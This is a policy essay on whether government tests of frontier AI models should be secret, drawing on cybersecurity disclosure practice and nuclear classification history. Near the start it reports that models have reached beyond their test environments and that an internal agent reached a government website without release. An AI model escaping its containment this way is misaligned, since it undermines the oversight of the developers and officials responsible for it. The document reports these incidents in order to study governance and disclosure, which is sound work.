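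Two cases from one company can't show how common such delays are, and nobody outside can count the incidents that companies have kept to themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. OpenAI set itself deadlines of six business days to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to news reports that Australian officials were reading in mid-September. Some state laws now require developers to report serious incidents to officials, but the filings are confidential.

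The Australian agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It reached a government website without being released, which supports the argument about undisclosed models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made the general point after the Hugging Face breach: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He and some other evaluators want outside testing during training, when companies currently share the least.

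### The accord's auditors

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 was partly a response to this run of incidents. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems;
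- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The first layer improves on Executive Order 14409 in one way, because it covers models during training and so should include some that the company never releases. The third layer could give an outsider regular access to the records that the public lacks.

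None of the six companies has to publish an audit result. Under the accord's text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee is to "oversee and receive reports" from the auditors, but the reports need not go any further. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes the same observation and adds that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing method. The company chooses its auditor and can be expected to pay for it. The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency, so a company that skipped the audit would risk only embarrassment, and perhaps only if someone found out.

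California laws signed in the autumn create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring, but the accord does not require companies to use auditors validated through it.

Under the dates set on December 3, the companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors. CNA (2026) reports that by the same day they also agreed to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, and that they agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. So an auditor hired on schedule could start work a month before those standards exist. That may be sensible if the auditor helps to write them, but the auditor would then be less independent when judging whether the company meets them.

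Of these steps, only the announcement due on December 31 has to be public, and it concerns a process. A company could meet every deadline while outsiders learned only that it had hired someone.

Companies can publish at least a summary of their audits. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose that each public summary cover the audit's scope, its assurance level, its conclusions and the reasons for them, while the board and sometimes a regulator read the full version. The accord's signatories could do this voluntarily. Readers would then know how much the auditor was allowed to see, which is the most basic fact about any audit.

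### Why the government's tests still matter

Companies probably hold far more information about frontier risk than the government does. Publishing the government's share could still matter, because a government test can show whether a company's public claims are true.

Suppose that a share $q$ of developers' reassuring reports are wrong. A published government test exposes a wrong report with probability $g$, and outside evaluators expose it with probability $e$. If the two work independently, the share of reports that are wrong and go uncorrected is

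$$q(1-g)(1-e)$$

If $q$ is 20%, $g$ is 50%, and outside evaluators are also good, with $e$ at 50%, then 5% of reports mislead the public when the government's tests are published and 10% when they are hidden. If the evaluators have a week and a usage cap, $e$ might be only 10%, which would raise those figures to 9% and 18%. Hiding the tests therefore adds nine percentage points in the second case, compared with five in the first, and the second case is closer to what Charnock and colleagues described. The numbers are invented, but whatever they are, publishing the government's tests prevents more misleading reports when the other checks are weaker.

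The government also has advantages that private evaluators lack. It can bring in people who know nuclear secrets, and it doesn't depend on developers for income. CAISI has received versions of models with weaker safeguards. Because the government can take a product off the market, as happened to Anthropic in June, its agencies also have less reason to worry about displeasing a company. UK AISI has some of these advantages too, but it works for another government.

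Several things weaken this reply. The American tests were never very independent, since companies agreed to them voluntarily and supplied the models. The 2024 reports appeared only after release. A secret test can also make the public safer if officials use a bad result to press a developer for better safeguards. But outsiders cannot find out how often that happens, and the developer's system card remains the only account they can read.

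Disclosure is also much easier to get from the government than from companies. CAISI could post its finished unclassified reports as soon as the White House allowed it. Getting equivalent information from companies would require new laws, or contracts that companies have little reason to sign.

The proposals for dealing with undisclosed models would make government secrecy matter more. The America First Policy Institute offers three: interpret the existing voluntary framework as covering undisclosed models, require the top companies to hand such models over as soon as they match the company's best, or have companies report on them, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. The proposals are meant to inform officials, and the institute doesn't propose telling the public. If the administration adopted any of the three and treated the results as it now treats benchmark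 scores, the government would be withholding, and might classify, information that companies withhold today. Officials would know much more about the most advanced models, but the public's knowledge would depend even more on what officials decided to release.

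## Does publication help attackers more than defenders? The record in cybersecurity

Supporters and critics of secrecy agree that some details of a dangerous test should stay private, but they disagree about how much publishing the rest would help attackers. Computer security has had the same disagreement for decades, because anyone who finds a flaw in a program has to decide whom to tell. The field also has some data on the results of those decisions.

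### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who publishes a flaw straight away gives attackers a chance to use it before there is a fix. Someone who tells only the program's maker may find that the maker does nothing. Most of the software industry has settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker.
2. The finder sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software, allows 90 days.
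3. The maker writes a fix and sends it to users.
4. The finder publishes the technical details. If the fix arrives on time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that people can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero generally publishes anyway.

The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. The wait after the fix is needed because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what changed. When Google fixed 229 flaws in its own Chrome browser on December 1, 2026, it likewise held back some technical details until more people had installed the update, according to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws*.

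In July 2025 Project Zero also started announcing, within about a week of each private report, which product had the flaw and when the deadline would expire. The notices contain nothing about how the flaw works, so the public can learn that a flaw exists nearly four months before it learns what the flaw is. This is close to the split that critics want for AI tests.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

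An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day has a reason not to report it, because it can use the flaw to break into foreign computers for as long as the maker doesn't know about it. The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. An unpublished version of the process dated from 2010, and the White House published a new charter in November 2017.

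Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the board's secretariat.

An agency that finds a zero-day submits it to the secretariat, and the other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree, the board discusses the case and can vote, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. When it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

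The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings:

- defense: how many people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether the maker can fix it and users will install the fix;
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how useful the flaw is, and whether the agency has another way to get the same result;
- commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if people learned that it had known;
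- international partnerships: the same question for relations with other countries.

The charter doesn't say how much weight each consideration should get, so two boards acting in good faith could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw. Under the charter, sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can also restrict what the board gets to decide.

In 2019 Congress required a yearly report, part of it unclassified. The first public count came out in early 2025. It showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had considered and kept secret in earlier years. It did not include the number of flaws the government was still keeping secret. In 2015 the NSA said it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. If that rate still held and applied to the whole government, the government would have kept about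 four flaws secret for the 39 it disclosed. Outsiders can't check whether the rate holds, so the 39 could be almost all of the flaws reviewed or a small share.

### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

One of the board's criteria is how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw independently. Two studies tried to estimate this in 2017 and got quite different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examines more than 200 zero-day exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. A private group of exploit developers supplied the records. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Many had not, so they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The mean time from a flaw's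 first discovery to its public disclosure was about 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile.

In *Taking Stock*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead counted how often two people reported the same flaw to the software's maker. They collected more than 4,300 serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL (a program that encrypts web traffic). They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

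Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of flaw each team studied. RAND's developers wanted their exploits to last, so they had good reason to choose flaws that others would miss. The Harvard team studied flaws that people had reported, in programs that thousands of researchers examine, often for a reward.

The two teams also counted different things. Ablon and Bogart counted a second discovery only if somebody made it public, so their figure is probably too low. If a Chinese agency found one of the flaws they studied and kept quiet, its discovery would not appear in their data. Herr and colleagues would also have missed second finders who kept quiet, as well as anyone who would have found the flaw after the maker fixed it. But researchers who use the same tools, or who rush to look at the same part of a program after a well-known bug, will produce more duplicates than independent searching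 would. Neither team could measure the chance that a hostile state holds the same flaw as the NSA, which is what the government needs to know.

Even the lower rate adds up. If outsiders find 5.7% of flaws a year, an agency that keeps one flaw for five years runs a 25% risk that somebody else finds it. At the Harvard rates, the risk is between 56% and 67%. For an agency that keeps 50 flaws, the chance that outsiders find at least one of them within a year is

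$$1-(1-0.057)^{50} \approx 0.95$$

At that rate, the agency should expect outsiders to find about three of the 50 flaws each year, or eight to ten at the Harvard rates. Both estimates assume that outsiders find each flaw independently and at a steady rate. So the RAND data makes a reasonable case for keeping a few carefully chosen flaws for a short time, but a much weaker one for keeping a large stockpile. Neither study covers the risk of theft.

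### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The main public account of how the agency handled it comes from former officials who spoke to the Washington Post in 2017.

- **By about 2012:** The NSA is using EternalBlue. It keeps the flaw secret for more than five years, although some officials worry about what would happen if the exploit got out.
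- **August 2016:** A group that calls itself the Shadow Brokers offers stolen NSA hacking tools for sale.
- **March 14, 2017:** Microsoft releases a fix for supported versions of Windows. The NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft.
- **April 14, 2017:** The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue for anyone to download.
- **May 12, 2017:** WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands payment, uses EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. It disrupts at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Microsoft releases a fix for older versions of Windows that it had stopped supporting.
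- **June 27, 2017:** NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that the US government later blamed on the Russian military, uses the same exploit along with other methods and spreads worldwide. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion.

Neither 2017 study would have predicted this, because nobody had to rediscover anything. The secret may also have been lost in a third way. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group with suspected links to China was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably copied them from an NSA attack it had observed.

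If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, the owners of most of the world's computers would have had years to install the fix. Some still wouldn't have installed it. Most of the infected machines in English hospitals ran a supported version of Windows for which the fix had been available for two months. Nobody outside the government can estimate what the agency learned from five years of using the exploit, so the public can't weigh the benefits of keeping the flaw secret against the harm.

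Microsoft announced in March that the file-sharing flaw existed and was serious, and no mass attack had followed by the time the working exploit was published in April. WannaCry came 28 days later. One case can't prove much, but it fits the view that the dangerous thing to publish is a usable method.

### AI bug-finding and the life of a secret

Both rediscovery studies describe a period when people did most of the searching. By mid-2026 that had changed. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome security team used Gemini models to automate finding, sorting and fixing flaws. On December 1, Google fixed 229 Chrome flaws, 21 of them critical. Xinyang Ge, an Anthropic researcher, had reported ten of the critical flaws. Google did not credit Anthropic's Claude with finding all ten, but Anthropic had reported 62 Chrome flaws in earlier research that used AI.

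If outsiders find flaws at a steady rate and AI multiplies that rate, the average life of a secret flaw falls in proportion. A fourfold increase would cut RAND's 6.9 years to about 21 months, and a tenfold increase to about eight months. Nobody knows the real multiplier. The Chrome numbers show that people are finding a lot of flaws, but not how often two people find the same one. Someone could measure this by repeating the Harvard count on 2026 bug reports.

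An older experiment comes closer to measuring overlap. In May 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could rediscover a flaw he had already found in the Linux operating system. He gave it the relevant code, about 3,300 lines, and it found the flaw in eight of 100 runs. At that rate, 36 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and would be cheap. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only one of 100 runs, but it also found a different flaw that he hadn't known about. Heelan already knew where to look, so these results overstate what an attacker without that knowledge could do. On the other hand, o3 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

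Many attackers and defenders also now use the same few models, whereas human researchers have different habits and look in different places. The two sides would therefore probably find the same vulnerabilities more often, even if the total number of discoveries stayed the same.

That would weaken the case for keeping zero-days secret, since the agency gets less use out of each one and the public runs more risk. But early publication wouldn't necessarily be safer, because AI also speeds up attackers who study a new fix. A maker with hundreds of reports may not finish within 90 days, and an attacker with a good model may need less time than that. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, expects software to end up safer after "two years of pretty scary disclosures", as Nolan (2026) reported in *‘This isn’t over’*.

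### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

On December 2, the NSA, ONCD and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies didn't name a company or an algorithm. On December 3, the White House repeated their assurance that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Many readers confused this with a separate result that Anthropic had just published. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told the Wall Street Journal the warning concerned a different discovery. Prince, whose company had received a briefing, also said the two were separate.

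| | Anthropic's lattice result, November 30 | The undisclosed discovery, December 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who found it | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | Unnamed American AI companies |
| What it affects | In theory, the basis of new standards meant to resist quantum computers | Unnamed systems in current use |
| How the attack works | Published in full | Withheld |
| What an attack would cost | Published estimate, far beyond any computer | Withheld |
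| Who checked it | Outside cryptographers | The government, in consultation with the companies |

**What Anthropic published.** The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA protect keys and digital signatures with problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic's models found a method for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems. Its running time grows roughly as

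$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block in the lattice and $k$ is the number of blocks. As $n$ grows, this rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the two standards fix $n$ at 256 and get stronger by adding blocks, which pushes up the exponent. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

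Anthropic had shared the work with several of the panel's members on November 16, so it followed something like coordinated disclosure. But over the next two weeks, hints from people who knew about the work set off rumors that AI had broken online banking. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reported experts' complaints about needless panic in boardrooms. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Anthropic could probably have announced early on, without revealing any mathematics, that the result didn't affect RSA or elliptic curves, the two older families of encryption that protect most traffic.

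The NSA published technical guidance along with its warning, and engineers immediately began using it to infer what the undisclosed discovery was. In the guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and allows P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Browsers and messaging apps such as Signal have relied on these curves for years.

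A hypothetical example shows how the official statements could all be true at once. The best public attack on an elliptic curve of $b$ bits takes about $2^{b/2}$ steps, or $2^{128}$ for a 256-bit curve. A new method that took $2^{b/3}$ steps would cut that to about $2^{85}$, which a rich state might manage against a few valuable targets. The method would take $2^{128}$ steps against P-384, a 384-bit curve. The threat would be immediate for those few targets but not widespread, and a bigger curve would be a sensible stopgap. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes a similar possibility, an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

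The NSA's list may instead just restate old policy. The agency did not claim that anybody had weakened the algorithms on it, and it had never approved any of them for national security systems under its current rules (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Kobeissi said that broken 256-bit curves remained a hypothesis, according to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

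Google's behavior is harder to explain as old policy. On December 3 it announced that from March 15, 2027 Chrome would stop trusting website certificates that depend on an issuing authority's key on P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. Martin (2026) noted in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google did not explain why it had chosen that curve. Website owners got about three months. Xataka's *Chrome da solo tres meses para retirar una pieza de los certificados* reports that earlier retirements allowed 13 months for Symantec certificates, more than a year and a half for two old versions of the web's encryption protocol, and almost two and a half years for the aging SHA-1 algorithm. Valsorda's reading seems the most likely, but nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed it.

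Withholding the method was almost certainly right if the method works. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* shows that even a company with its own browser needs months to move everyone off one elliptic curve, and there's no quick fix in the meantime. The NSA also says adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. No upgrade will protect the messages they already have.

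Withholding the name of the affected system is harder to defend. If Valsorda is right, the guidance revealed it within hours, and any foreign laboratory with a strong model knows which system to target. Meanwhile, some defenders had to guess. The companies had not told Mozilla what the discovery was, so it relied on public hints when it decided to have Firefox prefer P-384 to the 256-bit curves where the newer encryption wasn't available. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, a browser maker that has to ship the fix would expect to be told what it was fixing. The choice of whom to brief raises the same worry about favoritism as the choice of "trusted partners" for new models.

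The gap also let exaggeration spread. Prince told his followers to assume that the discoveries affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which was broader than the NSA's guidance. Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit curve, fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to about $50,900, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). If the curve really is weak, a full account might have caused a bigger fall.

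In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA had known about the weakness for more than a decade and spoke up only because AI models could now find it. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and required a much larger safety margin for elliptic curves than for RSA. It also advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves against spending much on the switch. The NSA attributed these changes to progress in quantum computing, but Wang finds this explanation unconvincing because quantum computers would threaten RSA too.

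The theory is possible, and if it's true, the equities process allowed the government to keep secret a weakness in much of the world's encryption for 11 years. But most of the evidence would look the same if the NSA had learned of the attack in November. An agency in a hurry would naturally point people to its existing list, which would include P-384 either way. Wang also treats the NSA's confidence in P-384 as a sign of long study, while Valsorda thinks P-384 only "might" be fine as an interim measure.

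### How far the comparison with AI testing carries

Coordinated disclosure works because publication usually does little harm once the maker has fixed the flaw and most people have installed the fix. There is no such point for a model's abilities. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Other developers will also probably reach the same ability within months. A 90-day rule would therefore be a poor fit for the questions and answers in a biological weapons test, or for prompts that get round a model's refusals. Both may need to stay secret for as long as they work.

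The lack of a fix is a reason to publish verdicts on whether a danger is real. If nobody can patch the ability, defenders have to prepare for it, and a hospital or a bank needs more than 90 days to replace old systems. They can start only once they know the danger is real. In December, even a vague warning prompted Chrome, Firefox and Cloudflare to act. Cloudflare moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

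A test score is also much less useful to an attacker than an exploit. A score of "six out of ten" contains no method, so it is more like a Project Zero notice than EternalBlue. The cryptography case shows that knowing only where to look can still help an attacker if it narrows a hard search to one target. But a score identifies only a model, and an attacker who can't measure that model usually can't use it either. UK AISI in effect assumes this is right when it publishes some of its cyber results.

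An AI cyber test can contain real zero-days, because testers may build tasks around unpatched flaws and a capable model may find new ones during the test. A classified benchmark full of such flaws would be a stockpile, and the flaws in it could be stolen or rediscovered by others. The government already has a board that decides what to do with zero-days, but it's unclear whether flaws found in tests under Executive Order 14409 go to that board.

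The board is far from transparent, since the NSA runs its secretariat and nobody publishes the number of flaws it keeps secret. But its charter and criteria are public, and the Commerce Department has a seat. Commerce has no such role in decisions about covered models under Executive Order 14409, and the public cannot read how the government decides whether an AI model is dangerous.

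## Does secrecy hide errors? The record of nuclear classification

Critics of secret AI testing also argue that nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. Nuclear secrecy is a better test of that claim than cybersecurity, where anyone with a copy of a program can look for its flaws. The US government has kept nuclear secrets for more than 80 years and has released enough old records to show some of what it kept secret.

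Secrecy can cause errors as well as hide them. On the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, General Leslie Groves let people know only what their own tasks required. Quist reports in *Security Classification of Information* that this policy caused a significant delay at least once. It also allegedly came close to causing a criticality accident, an uncontrolled chain reaction, at the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge. Workers who don't know what a material does can't know how much of it is dangerous to store in one place.

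### Secret from the moment it exists

Congress kept the wartime controls in peacetime. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators could not find a workable way to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made them more cautious. The Act that became law on August 1, 1946 created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Only the AEC could release this data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law but kept the definition almost unchanged.

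Lawyers call Restricted Data "born classified" because it becomes secret without any official's decision, even if the government neither owns the information nor paid for it. Quist notes that a private person without a clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

The AEC rarely had to go to court. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and all four complied. Since 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has been able to designate privately produced information as Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned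 a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the technical details of an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government said that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part, though it did not claim that Morland had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen any. The magazine turned down the offer, and the government sued.

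In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 barring the magazine from publishing Morland's article. He accepted that some of the information was already public and that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he found that Morland had put the pieces together more accurately than anyone had in print, and that the result could help "a medium size nation" avoid dead ends. He relied heavily on what he called a disparity of risk, because a mistake in silencing the magazine could be corrected later but a nuclear war could not be undone. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Most critics of secret AI testing accept a similar line, since they want the rules and verdicts made public but not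 the dangerous details.

The defendants returned to court in June after discovering that the government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake and that the Los Alamos laboratory's library had kept them on its open shelves for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three of the concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the bomb, so the officials in charge of the secret had lost control of it for years without noticing. Warren kept the injunction anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin reasoned that an accidental release did not legally put the reports in the public domain and that the evidence did not show whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

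In September other people published much the same information, and the government gave up trying to stop the article. *The Progressive* resisted the government's attempt to avoid a ruling, according to the magazine's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. Morland's article appeared in November (First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*). No appeals court decided whether the injunction was lawful, and Warren had not directly addressed the "born classified" idea, as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) points out.

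The Energy Department told the House committee that the Act had been an effective legal tool because a court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the Act had not suppressed the information. He suggested that the threat of enforcement mattered more than the law itself, and a department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true".

The committee also asked why the government had confirmed Morland's work by suing over it. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had sworn that Morland's description of the bomb's basic principles was generally correct. Foreign governments now knew which of several published theories to believe. The NSA may have made the same mistake in December 2026, when it issued guidance that pointed readers to the encryption the agency was worried about.

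### Two studies of reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors resemble commercial AI models more than bombs do, because private companies built and sold them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting reactors and keeping them safe. Its two main attempts to measure reactor risk had very different histories.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory's study WASH-740 estimated that if a reactor lost its coolant and both its emergency cooling and its containment building failed, the accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and called such an accident extremely unlikely, with a chance of about one in a million per reactor per year.

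Congress asked for an update in 1964. The new estimates of harm were worse because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives figures of up to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. To put these numbers in context, the AEC commissioned new estimates of how likely an accident was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), one contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident. AEC staff thought these estimates were useless.

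The AEC did not publish the update. Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes that "it was not secret", meaning that nobody had classified it. In the terms used for AI tests, it was withheld information. The AEC refused to give it to antinuclear groups and to Senator Mike Gravel, though it promised Gravel a new study. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC concluded that it had to release the update. WISE International, an antinuclear group, attributes the release to a FOIA request by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Both accounts could be right, since such lawsuits usually follow a refused request.

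The new study became WASH-1400, also called the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, the MIT nuclear engineer who led it. His team drew "fault trees", diagrams that trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies can combine with human errors to cause an accident. An analyst who knows how often each part fails can calculate the chance of the whole sequence. AEC leaders hoped the study would supersede WASH-740. In early 1973 one commissioner, James Ramey, still opposed any study of consequences, and joked that he was against it if it showed even one death.

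Rasmussen's early guess was the familiar one in a million. By the time his team published a draft in 1974, its figure for a meltdown was about one in 17,000. If $p$ is the chance per reactor per year, the chance of at least one accident among 100 reactors over 30 years, or 3,000 reactor-years, is

$$1-(1-p)^{3000}$$

| Estimate | Chance per reactor per year | Chance of at least one in 3,000 reactor-years |
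| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert opinion, 1957 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| Contractor's estimate for the 1965 update | At most 1 in 500 | At most 99.8% |
| Second estimate for the 1965 update | 1 in 100,000,000 or less | 0.003% or less |
| Rasmussen's draft, 1974 | About 1 in 17,000 | 16% |

These estimates do not all describe exactly the same event, and Rasmussen expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. But his estimate was roughly 60 times the one regulators had used for years. His team also found that the largest risks came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several safety systems at once, rather than from the huge pipe breaks regulators had worried about most.

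The final report came out in October 1975, and critics attacked it. Representative Morris Udall complained in particular about its executive summary, which compared reactors favorably with other dangers. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included both the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and a member from the electric power industry's research institute.

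The Lewis group liked the method and much of the analysis, but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and had issued a summary that did not properly describe the report. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. In the policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It told staff to hand out the Rasmussen report only with the Lewis report attached. It kept the fault trees, and later told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for the study as a whole.

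Publishing WASH-1400 therefore made a full correction possible. A member of Congress could ask for an independent review, and engineers could keep the useful parts of the report and drop the rest. The case also partly answers the worry that published summaries mislead, since critics caught the misleading summary because they could compare it with the whole report.

The withheld update received no such correction. Rasmussen dismissed its worst-case figures in 1973 as "far from reality", and he may have been right. If the AEC had published them in 1965, other experts could have said so eight years earlier.

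But publication did not work quickly or prevent every harm. The NRC took more than three years to disown the summary. Ten weeks after it did, a small loss of coolant and a series of operator mistakes partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had pointed to that kind of accident in its published report, but Wellock says the NRC put the report's insights into its rules only after the accident.

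### Fallout from Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout drifted east onto inhabited atolls, and the military took two to three days to evacuate the people there.

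On March 11 the AEC announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been exposed to "some radioactivity", that nobody had burns and that all were well. Many people from Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, had already been vomiting. Skin burns and hair loss followed within days.

The public learned more because of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, that the AEC had not known was there. Its 23 crew members came home sick in mid-March, a newspaper broke the story, and Japanese scientists analyzed the ash from the deck. The boat's radio operator died that September. The AEC did not publish its own account of the fallout's spread until February 1955, when it reported that some 7,000 square miles had been so contaminated that survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter.

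The AEC had a real security reason for some of this secrecy. The chemistry of fallout can reveal a bomb's design, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat used the Japanese measurements to work out that much of Bravo's energy came from its uranium casing. But Soviet scientists could collect fallout too, and the islanders' health revealed nothing about the design. The size of the contaminated area revealed little about it either, and American cities needed to know that size to plan for a war.

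### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body handles it. Almost none of the patients knew what they were getting. When the civilian AEC took over in January 1947, its leaders reacted strongly and set requirements for future research on people, but they also decided to keep the injections secret, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction*. President Clinton appointed the committee in 1994 to investigate the experiments.

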